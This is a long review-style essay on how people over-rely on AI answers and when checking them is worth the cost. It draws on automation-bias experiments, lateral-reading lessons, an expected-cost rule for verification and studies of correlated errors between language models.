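Experts resist wrong advice better than novices, but they are far from immune. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

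| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were good. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were bad, and then even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. This is a problem for hospitals that use ordinary cases to judge how well staff work with AI, because the AI will usually be right and a novice will look nearly as good as an expert.

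*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI outputs more often. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, more advanced training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but the analysis included only 20 residents, so the true effect could be considerably smaller.

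Experts probably do better because they can work out an answer themselves. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were also less likely to follow wrong advice, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. Trust was unrelated to checking in Pyae's survey, but Pyae asked people whether they generally double-check, whereas Shaw and Nave recorded how participants responded to particular wrong answers. People may sincerely believe in double-checking and still accept a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer.

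Hardly anyone is an expert on questions like the scholarship deadline. A professor who has read thousands of applications can probably spot a weak essay at once, but may know no more than the applicant about this year's deadline.

### Whether laboratory results carry over

Participants in these experiments usually have little to lose. Those in Spatharioti's study received $4 regardless of how well they chose a car, and they didn't have to drive it. An applicant whose funding depends on a date has a much better reason to be careful, and Shaw and Nave's third study suggests that such reasons matter.

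High stakes don't eliminate over-reliance, however. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment. The lawyers who filed invented cases also had a lot to lose.

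In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of software developers, 99 percent said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line before running it. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers were more careful and often treated AI suggestions as drafts to evaluate and modify. The two findings are compatible, since a developer who reviews most of several hundred suggestions will still miss some bugs. Neither study planted errors, so neither gives an over-reliance rate. Bo's experiment with novice programmers comes closer to measuring one, because the researchers controlled how each chatbot behaved.

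AI answers are also wrong much more often in these experiments than in real use. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half of the time and Dratsch's suggestions about a quarter of the time, while roughly 7 percent of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were wrong on a test designed to be hard. The same over-reliance rate does much less harm when errors are rarer. A user who follows 80 percent of wrong answers acts on 40 errors in every 100 answers if half are wrong, but on fewer than six if 7 percent are wrong.

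That rate might change if errors were rarer. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so participants may be more alert than they would be with a better assistant. But planted errors can also be unusually tempting. Shaw and Nave deliberately used mistakes that people tend to make themselves. The error in Spatharioti's study wasn't planted, though, and it fooled everyone who received it.

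Some experiments also restrict checking. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use Google or textbooks, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids. Those participants could still work through a problem again, but they couldn't open the official page, as the applicant can. These experiments therefore mainly show how well people judge an answer from its content, and are weaker evidence of how people behave when they can easily open a source.

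### Whether following the AI is a mistake at all

A high over-reliance rate does not prove bad judgement. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". If a source is right more often than we are, and we can't tell which of its answers are wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time. Someone who does this with an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time will have an over-reliance rate of 100 percent but will still be right 95 percent of the time.

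The objection applies well to Shaw and Nave's own first study. Participants working alone were right 46 percent of the time and the assistant was right about 50 percent of the time, so following it blindly would have been slightly better than ignoring it. Participants with access to it averaged about 51 percent. If they had kept using it in the same way, they would have done better without it only if it had been wrong on more than about 64 percent of the questions. They also didn't know that the researchers had tampered with it, and people who had used ChatGPT before had good reason to expect it to do well on short reasoning problems.

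But the objection applies only if people can't do better, and the third study shows that they sometimes can. With payment and feedback, people answered 64 percent of the questions correctly on their own, while the assistant was right only half of the time. They still followed most of its wrong advice, and averaged 63 percent on the questions where it was available, because its right answers helped them about as much as its wrong answers hurt them.

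The objection also doesn't explain why people became more confident with an assistant that was wrong half of the time. It can be reasonable to act on an uncertain answer, as people do with weather forecasts, but they should remain uncertain. An applicant who writes the assistant's date in the calendar loses very little if they still regard it as unconfirmed, but if they now feel sure of it, they no longer have a reason to look it up.

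The defence is weakest where people could easily have got a better answer. Spatharioti's participants could make up to ten queries for each pair of cars, and those who asked for the facts separately got them right. Those who pasted in the question and took the first answer had some reason to expect it to be correct, since the tool had usually been right four times in a row. But this was the one case where that record didn't apply, and nothing in the answer prompted them to ask again.

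## How checking becomes a habit, and why it lapses

Some of Spatharioti's participants avoided the wrong figure because they happened to ask for each fact separately, not because they suspected a mistake. A habit like that would also protect the scholarship applicant, who would have no reason to suspect a plausible but wrong deadline. But people have to acquire such habits, and they have little reason to keep one up when the assistant is nearly always right.

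### Careful use first, automatic acceptance later

Before chatbots became common, philosophers were discussing how people should learn to use online sources. Schwengerer's *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind* starts from Richard Heersmink's proposal that internet users need intellectual virtues, which are learned character traits such as carefulness and open-mindedness. Online, these traits require some knowledge of how a site works. For example, a careful Google user knows that marketing specialists try to push their clients' pages up the results, and so looks beyond the first result.

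Schwengerer argues that these virtues conflict with Clark and Chalmers's account of the extended mind, and imagines two museum workers with poor memories. Gotto looks up historical events on his phone during conversations and immediately repeats what he finds on the first websites. Sgotto compares the results, picks the most promising and takes much longer to reply. On Clark and Chalmers's account, the web can be part of Gotto's mind but not Sgotto's, because only Gotto accepts what he finds automatically, even though Sgotto is the more responsible thinker.

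One objection is that nobody expects people to scrutinise their own memories this way, so they shouldn't have to scrutinise a tool that does the same job. Schwengerer replies that it is much easier to plant a false belief in a tool than in someone's memory. Anyone could write a false restaurant address in Otto's notebook in a few seconds without him suspecting it. People should therefore take more care with sources that false information can easily enter. A language model seems to need at least as much care as a notebook, since it can produce a false date without anybody planting it.

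This is a version of the dilemma Clark described in 2015. Schwengerer responds by treating integration with a tool as a matter of degree. On this view, the web can be quite well integrated into Sgotto's thinking, even though he doesn't trust it automatically, because he uses it constantly and it lets him do things he otherwise couldn't. This may be right about the mind, but Sgotto still has to compare search results in the middle of every conversation.

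Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, propose that people should be careful at first and can later relax.

1. A new user examines a system's answers critically.
2. The user learns how reliable the system is, and for which purposes.
3. This knowledge justifies accepting its answers automatically for those purposes.
4. The user therefore needs intellectual virtues to establish trust, but not every time they use the system.

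Smart and Clowes compare this to friendship. Once we know a friend is trustworthy, we stop monitoring everything they do, and if we start again, the trust may be about to end. This trust can be selective. Someone might accept Google's direct answers to factual questions but look carefully through the websites it lists.

Smart and Clowes asked Google ten history questions, such as who was married to Louis XVI, and it got all of them right. They acknowledge that ten questions are too few to generalise from. A system that is wrong one time in ten would still answer all ten correctly about a third of the time. The answers were also well known, unlike the deadline for a particular scholarship.

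Another difficulty is that systems change. Michael Lynch reported in 2016 that Google had answered a question about what happened to the dinosaurs with a creationist text. When Smart and Clowes asked the same question in October 2020, they got a conventional account of the extinction. They concede that if a system's reliability varies from year to year, users may have to keep verifying its answers.

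AI assistants change faster than that, and not always for the better. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more often than its predecessor when it doesn't know an answer, so someone who had learned to trust the older model might trust the newer one too much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) encourages developers to tell users about changes so they can adjust their expectations. To do that well, users would need to know which kinds of answers had become less reliable.

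*Extended Cognition and the Internet* reports that Clark once thought Google was unlikely to become part of anyone's mind, because people evaluate what they find there. Pew's browsing records suggest that people now evaluate less than Clark expected, at least with AI summaries. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is part of our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources. If so, advice to keep AI at a distance is unlikely to work for long, and users will need good estimates of what to trust and when. Under Smart and Clowes's proposal, users can form these estimates only if they learn the right lessons from experience with an assistant.

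### What experience can teach

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions work well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they explored their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue brings stored information to mind. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about specific cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature.

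Good background monitoring of AI answers would work in much the same way. Kahneman and Klein think such skill develops only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses and fire commanders work in fairly regular environments, but stock pickers don't, because a stock's price would already reflect any useful public information.

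Whether AI use meets these conditions depends on the task. A programmer who runs suggested code may see it crash within a minute, and after enough crashes may start to recognise bad suggestions on sight. The applicant gets feedback late or never, and even immediate feedback couldn't teach anyone to recognise a wrong date that looks like a right one. When a new model replaces the old one, the signs users learned may no longer indicate errors.

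Kahneman and Klein note that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. A programmer who catches an assistant's coding errors all day may wrongly expect to notice a false date too. People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill, and confidence is a poor guide because they often feel confident when information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. AI answers are usually consistent, so they can inspire confidence even when they are poorly supported.

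Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for situations where this happens. Hogarth gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed these intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself. An applicant who checks every date by asking the assistant whether it is sure has a milder version of this problem, since each yes makes the applicant more confident but adds little evidence.

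When cues are weak, a simple rule often does better than an expert's judgement, partly because people apply their own standards inconsistently. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. The models were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they were based on. By analogy, an applicant may do better to look up every deadline than to decide each time whether a date feels right.

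### Learning from a failure

If people learn from errors they discover, trainers could arrange for them to discover some. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults in the system, and participants could accept its diagnosis or first check it by clicking on gauges, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two other tasks, which left them less attention for checking.

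In one of these experiments, published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, some of the 24 participants saw the aid fail during training, and they later checked it more thoroughly than the others did. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 percent of the participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied a larger sample of 88 engineering students. They had trained all the students to diagnose faults without the aid and warned them always to check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Every student then saw a run of correct diagnoses followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier, nine (20 percent) accepted the final diagnosis, compared with two (5 percent)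 of the 44 who had.

Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who saw it fail early trusted it much less at first, but their trust largely recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking didn't decline as trust returned. They looked at an average of 97 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 percent for students who hadn't seen a failure. This is some of the best evidence that people can regain trust in a source and still check it, though two hours is a short time to test whether a habit lasts.

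All of Reichenbach's students received a warning, and the early failure reduced errors beyond any effect of that warning, though it didn't eliminate them. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Instructions may be much less effective than the experience of nearly accepting a wrong answer.

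People can draw a narrow lesson from a failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) examined a different kind of failure, in which the aid sometimes raised no alarm when a fault occurred. Of the 23 students who completed the experiment, about half had encountered two missed alarms in training, while the rest had only been told that failures were possible. The next time the aid missed a fault, 18 percent of the first group overlooked it too, compared with 80 percent of the second. By the following missed alarm, the second group had caught up, with 22 percent overlooking the fault, apparently because they had learned from one failure to watch the system themselves.

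However, students who had experienced missed alarms didn't check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Both groups looked at about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and 74 percent of all the students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. If AI users learn in the same way, someone who has been embarrassed by an invented reference may start looking up references but still accept dates without checking them. A teacher who wanted students to check both would then have to let them find errors in both.

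The experiments were small, and the participants were engineering students who knew how to diagnose the faults themselves. AI users often lack comparable expertise in what they ask about, but they can still look up some facts, such as a deadline.

### Teaching people to check

People can also learn about AI's failures from a course, before experiencing them. *Distributed learning* argues that schools and universities should teach people how to evaluate online information, because learning by trial and error is slow and people can end up using ineffective methods and sticking with them. For example, an applicant who checks dates by rereading the answer, and has never missed a deadline, has no reason to find a better method.

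Courses can change how people use AI, at least briefly. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school students worked with a language model on science problems. Students who hadn't taken it struggled to choose effective prompts and challenge unsatisfactory answers. The paper suggests that the workshop may have introduced useful habits but is unlikely to have produced stable expertise. It also recommends judging such courses by what students do as well as what they report.

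Self-reports can improve for reasons largely unrelated to checking. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the role of a language model in training, while a control group of 133 did something else. The first group then rated their AI literacy higher, averaging 55.2 compared with 51.4. But trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 after the exercise and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. The researchers suggest this was because both groups had learned about AI's limitations. The study was mainly about persuasion, so these ratings don't show whether anyone would check more answers.

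People who know more about AI may not use it any less. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on language models, but not how much. Motivation was the main predictor of the amount. The paper concludes that courses should aim to have students use AI more critically rather than use it less. That seems sensible, since an applicant who asks an assistant about everything and looks up the dates is safer than one who rarely uses it but believes every answer.

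### Leaving the page

When professional fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar website, they quickly leave it and look up the organisation behind it in other sources. This habit is particularly easy to teach. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, named it lateral reading because fact-checkers open new browser tabs instead of reading down the page.

In one study, ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated websites. One task was to compare articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American paediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did. The historians were expert readers, but many stayed on the page and judged it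 by its appearance, references and tone.

Wineburg and colleagues later tested lessons in lateral reading with 499 American high-school students. Those who received six lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes. This is encouraging because the lessons took place in ordinary classrooms, but the trial doesn't show that students kept up the habit in their own time.

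Lateral reading suits AI answers because it doesn't depend on finding something wrong with the text. It needs some adaptation, however, because an AI answer may draw on many sources or none. Users often have to find out who would know the answer before they can ask whether that source is reliable. In the deadline case this is easy, since the scholarship's own page is the authority, but the applicant still has to check that the page is for the right year.

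People who know how to check an answer may still forget to do it. An if-then plan, which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention, can make them more likely to remember. The applicant might decide, "If an answer gives me a date I will act on, I will open the official page," rather than just resolving to be more careful with AI. The plan links a specific situation to a specific action, so the situation can prompt the action without a fresh decision. With enough repetition, the check may become a habit.

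In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found that the plans helped people achieve their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. None of these tests involved chatbots, so the size of the effect may differ for checking AI answers. But if-then plans mainly need a situation that people can easily recognise, and an AI answer that contains a date is one example.

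Users also need to know which situations to include in an if-then plan. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues in an AI's output, such as expressions of confidence, from information about how accurate the AI is in a particular context. Information about accuracy is more useful for the plan because users can act on it before reading the answer. A plan such as "If it sounds unsure, I will check" would fail whenever the assistant confidently gave last year's date.

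### When errors become rare

A habit of checking may weaken if the checks never find an error. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a loop in which correct advice increases trust, trust reduces the effort people put into checking, and the lack of bad consequences encourages them to put in even less. This loop can continue for longer when the aid is more reliable.

When errors are rare, people who are still looking for them are also more likely to miss them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything tended to give up each search too soon.

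If the same thing happens with AI answers, users will be more likely to miss each remaining error as models improve, but they could still miss fewer errors overall. Suppose people miss wrong answers at the rates at which Wolfe's participants missed tools. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, they will miss 16. If only 10 are wrong, they will miss 3, which is a larger share but a smaller number. The better model is still much safer, unless people respond to its record by using it for riskier decisions or by no longer checking its answers.

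Finding a tool in a cluttered image is quite different from judging a sentence, and the evidence from automated aids is mixed. Among Reichenbach's students who hadn't seen an early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20. The longer run of success didn't make them more likely to err, but regular users of AI see far more than 20 correct answers. The chatbot experiments on over-reliance can't show whether a long run of correct answers makes people more likely to miss an error, because their assistants were wrong so often.

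People can also check an answer without taking in the result. Eleven students in Reichenbach's study followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't looked at every relevant reading, but the other five had. When asked what they had seen, four of those five couldn't report it correctly, and three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

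People are especially likely to misread what they see during a habitual check, because they do it without much thought and nearly always find what they expect. An applicant who opens the scholarship page for the fiftieth time may glance at "8 January" and see the 15th, the date they expected. One solution is to make the check depend less on noticing a difference. If the applicant always copies the date into the calendar from the official page, and never from the assistant, the right date goes in even if they don't notice the assistant's mistake.

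### Losing the skill behind the check

Some checks require knowledge that people may lose if AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how well experienced doctors did without the AI once they were used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

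Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study was observational, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Three months seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much ability. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would be just as bad for patients but probably easier to reverse.

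In experiments with the simulated spacecraft, Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended what to do, and one that carried out the whole repair once the participant agreed. Participants had trouble returning to manual work only after using the third aid, but insufficient checking occurred with all three. Keeping people involved in a task may therefore preserve their skills without making them more vigilant.

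Students who use AI may fail to develop skills in the first place. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students with help from ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students with help from a human expert, but did much less to monitor and regulate their own work. The researchers call this "metacognitive laziness". However, they observed students during only one task, which is weaker evidence about what the students could do later without help.

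*The extended hollowed mind* argues that the risk depends on which tasks people hand over. Using a tool to retrieve facts or carry out a procedure is often reasonable, but language models can also synthesise and evaluate information, which lets people skip the effort that would build their own reasoning. On this argument, an applicant who never memorises a deadline can still check it just as well, because opening the official page takes hardly any skill. But a student who always asks AI to explain why a ball bounces lower each time may never learn enough physics to recognise a bad explanation.

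## When a check is worth its cost

People who know how to check an answer still have to decide whether to bother. Opening the scholarship page takes the applicant about a minute, but verifying every claim in a long AI-written report could take a day, and most of the claims would be right. Users can do a short calculation to work out which checks are worth the effort, and when it is enough to check only the answers that look suspicious.

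### The rule for a single answer

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong and q the chance that a check catches an error. Acting on a wrong answer causes a loss, L, and a check costs c, measured in the same units. A user who doesn't check expects to lose p × L. A user who checks always pays c, and still suffers the loss if the answer is wrong and the check misses the error:

cost without a check = p × L

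cost with a check = c + p × (1 − q) × L

Checking is better when it makes the total cost lower. Subtracting p × (1 − q) × L from both sides gives the rule:

check when p × q × L > c

Suppose 5 percent of an assistant's answers are wrong, a wrong answer wastes an hour, and a check takes two minutes and catches 80 percent of errors. If the user never checks, errors waste an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes per answer. If the user checks every answer, the checks and the errors they miss take an average of 2 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 60 = 2.6 minutes per answer, so checking saves 0.4 minutes.

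The gain is small, and it would disappear if the error rate fell below about 4.2 percent (2 ÷ 48). People who check less as models improve may therefore be using their time sensibly. But suppose that missing the scholarship deadline would be as bad for the applicant as losing 100 hours, and that a one-minute look at the official page catches 95 percent of errors. The check is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is more than about 1 in 5,700, and the applicant has no reason to think the assistant is that reliable.

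Besides accepting or checking an answer, users can discard it or pay for a model with a lower error probability p. In *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people handle AI-generated content, the simulated user may discard an item, depending on trust, the stakes and how much effort the user has left. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) uses an economic model to compare a cheap AI model that hallucinates 20 percent of the time with a more expensive one that does so 13 percent of the time. In its numerical example, the cheap model with more checking is better overall as long as fewer than about a quarter of users have a lot to lose from an error.

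### Checking only suspicious answers

Most people check only some answers. Suppose the same user's background monitoring flags 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, and the user checks only those. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong. Monitoring flags 30 of these and 95 of the 950 right answers, so the user spends 250 minutes on 125 checks. The checks catch 24 errors and leave 26, which waste 1,560 minutes. The total is 1,810 minutes, or 1.81 minutes per answer.

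Now suppose the monitoring flags 10 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. The user makes 100 checks in 200 minutes and catches only 4 errors. The 46 missed errors waste 2,760 minutes, so the total is 2,960 minutes, or 2.96 minutes per answer.

| What the user checks | Checks per 1,000 answers | Errors left | Minutes lost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 3.00 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 10 | 2.60 |
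| Flagged answers, informative signs | 125 | 26 | 1.81 |
| Flagged answers, uninformative signs | 100 | 46 | 2.96 |

Informative signs help the user tell which answers are worth checking. In the example, 24 percent of flagged answers are wrong, so checking one saves 11.5 minutes on average. Only 2.3 percent of unflagged answers are wrong, so checking one would save 1.1 minutes, less than the two minutes it takes. When the signs are uninformative, the error rate is 5 percent in both groups, and the user skips 900 checks worth making.

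Selective checking is therefore worthwhile only when warning signs appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and a small difference may not be enough. If 10 percent of right answers raise a false alarm, the signs have to flag more than about 26 percent of errors before checking only flagged answers beats checking everything. Friedman and colleagues found that people doubted 31 percent of wrong long answers and 21 percent of right ones. At those rates, this user would lose 2.69 minutes per answer with selective checking and would do better to check everything. At the rates for medium-length answers, the loss with selective checking would be 2.12 minutes.

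### What the average hides

An average loss of an hour per error could mean that every error wastes an hour, or that 59 errors out of 60 are harmless and the other one wastes 60 hours. In the second case, a user who can tell which answers might lead to the 60-hour error should check only those. People may also reasonably do more to guard against a severe loss than the rule calls for, as they do when they buy insurance. Someone who asks a thousand small questions can expect bad luck to even out, but the applicant may apply for this scholarship only once.

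Errors can also come in clusters. Suppose the applicant asks ten questions about the scholarship, each with a 5 percent chance of a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one answer is wrong. If every answer depends on whether the assistant found this year's page, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten are wrong. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, but in the second, checking one answer can alert the applicant to all ten mistakes. If the date is wrong, the applicant has a strong reason to look up the word limit too.

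The person who decides whether to check may not be the one who suffers from the error. Suppose a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes of the user's time and 40 minutes of a colleague's. The check is still worth 2.4 minutes to the two of them together, but only 0.8 to the user, who will skip it if they consider only their own time. An invented citation wastes the time of the opposing lawyers and the court as well as that of the lawyer who filed it.

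### Checks that repeat the original mistake

The value of q depends on whether the check is likely to go wrong in the same way as the answer. Suppose two checks each miss 20 percent of errors. If they miss errors independently, both will miss only 4 percent. If the second check misses every error the first one missed, both will miss 20 percent, and the second check will have made the user more confident without catching any more errors.

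Asking the same model whether it is sure is the clearest case of a check that isn't independent. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows mathematically that such methods are limited in how well they can estimate calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Without known correct answers, any estimate of calibration, including one based on the model's own judgement or on repeated answers, can be off by at least 50 percentage points in the worst case. The error may be much smaller in ordinary cases, but a user can't tell from the model alone whether theirs is one of them.

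A model from another company is only a partly independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

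Asking several models could still expose errors. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model nearly always gave a different answer. But a user who saw the disagreement wouldn't know which answer was right without opening the statute.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested second opinions on 30 longer pieces of work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh conversation, found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. If the two models' successes had been independent, they would have found about 96, so they missed the same errors somewhat more often than chance would predict.

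The second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, asking Claude to review the work again in the same conversation did worse than a single review in a fresh conversation. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song didn't check the matches by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

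Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, and more than two-thirds of GPT-5.4's objections didn't correspond to a planted error. Some may have been about real flaws, but a user would have to investigate each one, so checking with a second model takes more work than it seems to.

### Random spot checks

The rule requires an estimate of p, which users can get by checking a random sample of answers and counting the errors. What to conclude is less obvious when the sample contains no errors.

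If a user checks n independent answers and finds no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. If the error rate is p, the chance that all n answers are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is large, that chance falls to 5 percent at a p of almost exactly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30.

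A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Sixty right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 5 percent. In the worked example, checking stops being worthwhile when p × q falls below 2 ÷ 60, or 1 in 30. Spot checks reveal only the errors that a check catches, so a run without errors puts an upper limit on p × q. The user would need 90 error-free spot checks, or three hours' work, to be 95 percent confident that routine checks were no longer worth the time.

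This upper limit isn't an estimate of the error rate, however. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits in further calculations to be conservative may make worse decisions. A user who finds no errors in 60 checks and treats the 5 percent limit as the error rate will check too much if published tests suggest the rate is nearer 1 percent. It is better to combine the spot checks with whatever else is known about the model.

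Spot checks are also less effective on long texts with few errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a text that is equally likely to contain two false claims or none. To be 80 percent sure that the text has no false claims, a reader has to check 5 claims if it contains 10, or 40 if it contains 80, and find nothing wrong.

All of this assumes that the error rate stays the same. When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, the user's 90 checks were of a model they no longer use. The old results are still some evidence if the new model is similar, but updates don't always reduce errors. A user who depends on the old figure should check a new sample that includes each type of claim that matters, since 90 correct answers about grammar are little evidence that the assistant will get deadlines right.

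### Changing the cost of a check

Researchers have tried to get people to check AI answers more by making them stop and think, an approach that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. One design made people wait for the AI's suggestion, which gave them time to form their own answer. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

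Participants who saw a suggestion with a simple explanation followed 64 percent of the AI's wrong picks, and those with cognitive forcing followed 48 percent. But on the same questions, people without AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the cognitive forcing group. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but across all questions, including those where the AI was right, it led to no better decisions than simple explanations did.

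Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, much as the rule recommends. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. The AI sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted, and a wrong path always went through a wall.

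The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in large ones, where finding the exit unaided took a lot of effort. A written list of directions ("left, left, up") didn't help, presumably because following it was almost as much work as solving the maze. When the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, nobody followed the wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one.

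These results are good evidence that over-reliance isn't just a fixed weakness of human thinking, but they depend on an unusually helpful kind of explanation. Anyone who traced the path through the maze would discover the mistake, because the path would run into a wall. A paragraph explaining why a deadline is 15 January may contain nothing that would reveal a wrong date.

Prompts can work in open-ended tasks too, though people may not recognise which ones help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing along with the draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Using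 both prompts was no better than asking about assumptions alone.

### Explanations and citations that raise trust

An aid can make people trust an answer more without helping them judge it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some answers came with one or five citations, and for some participants these were random links taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

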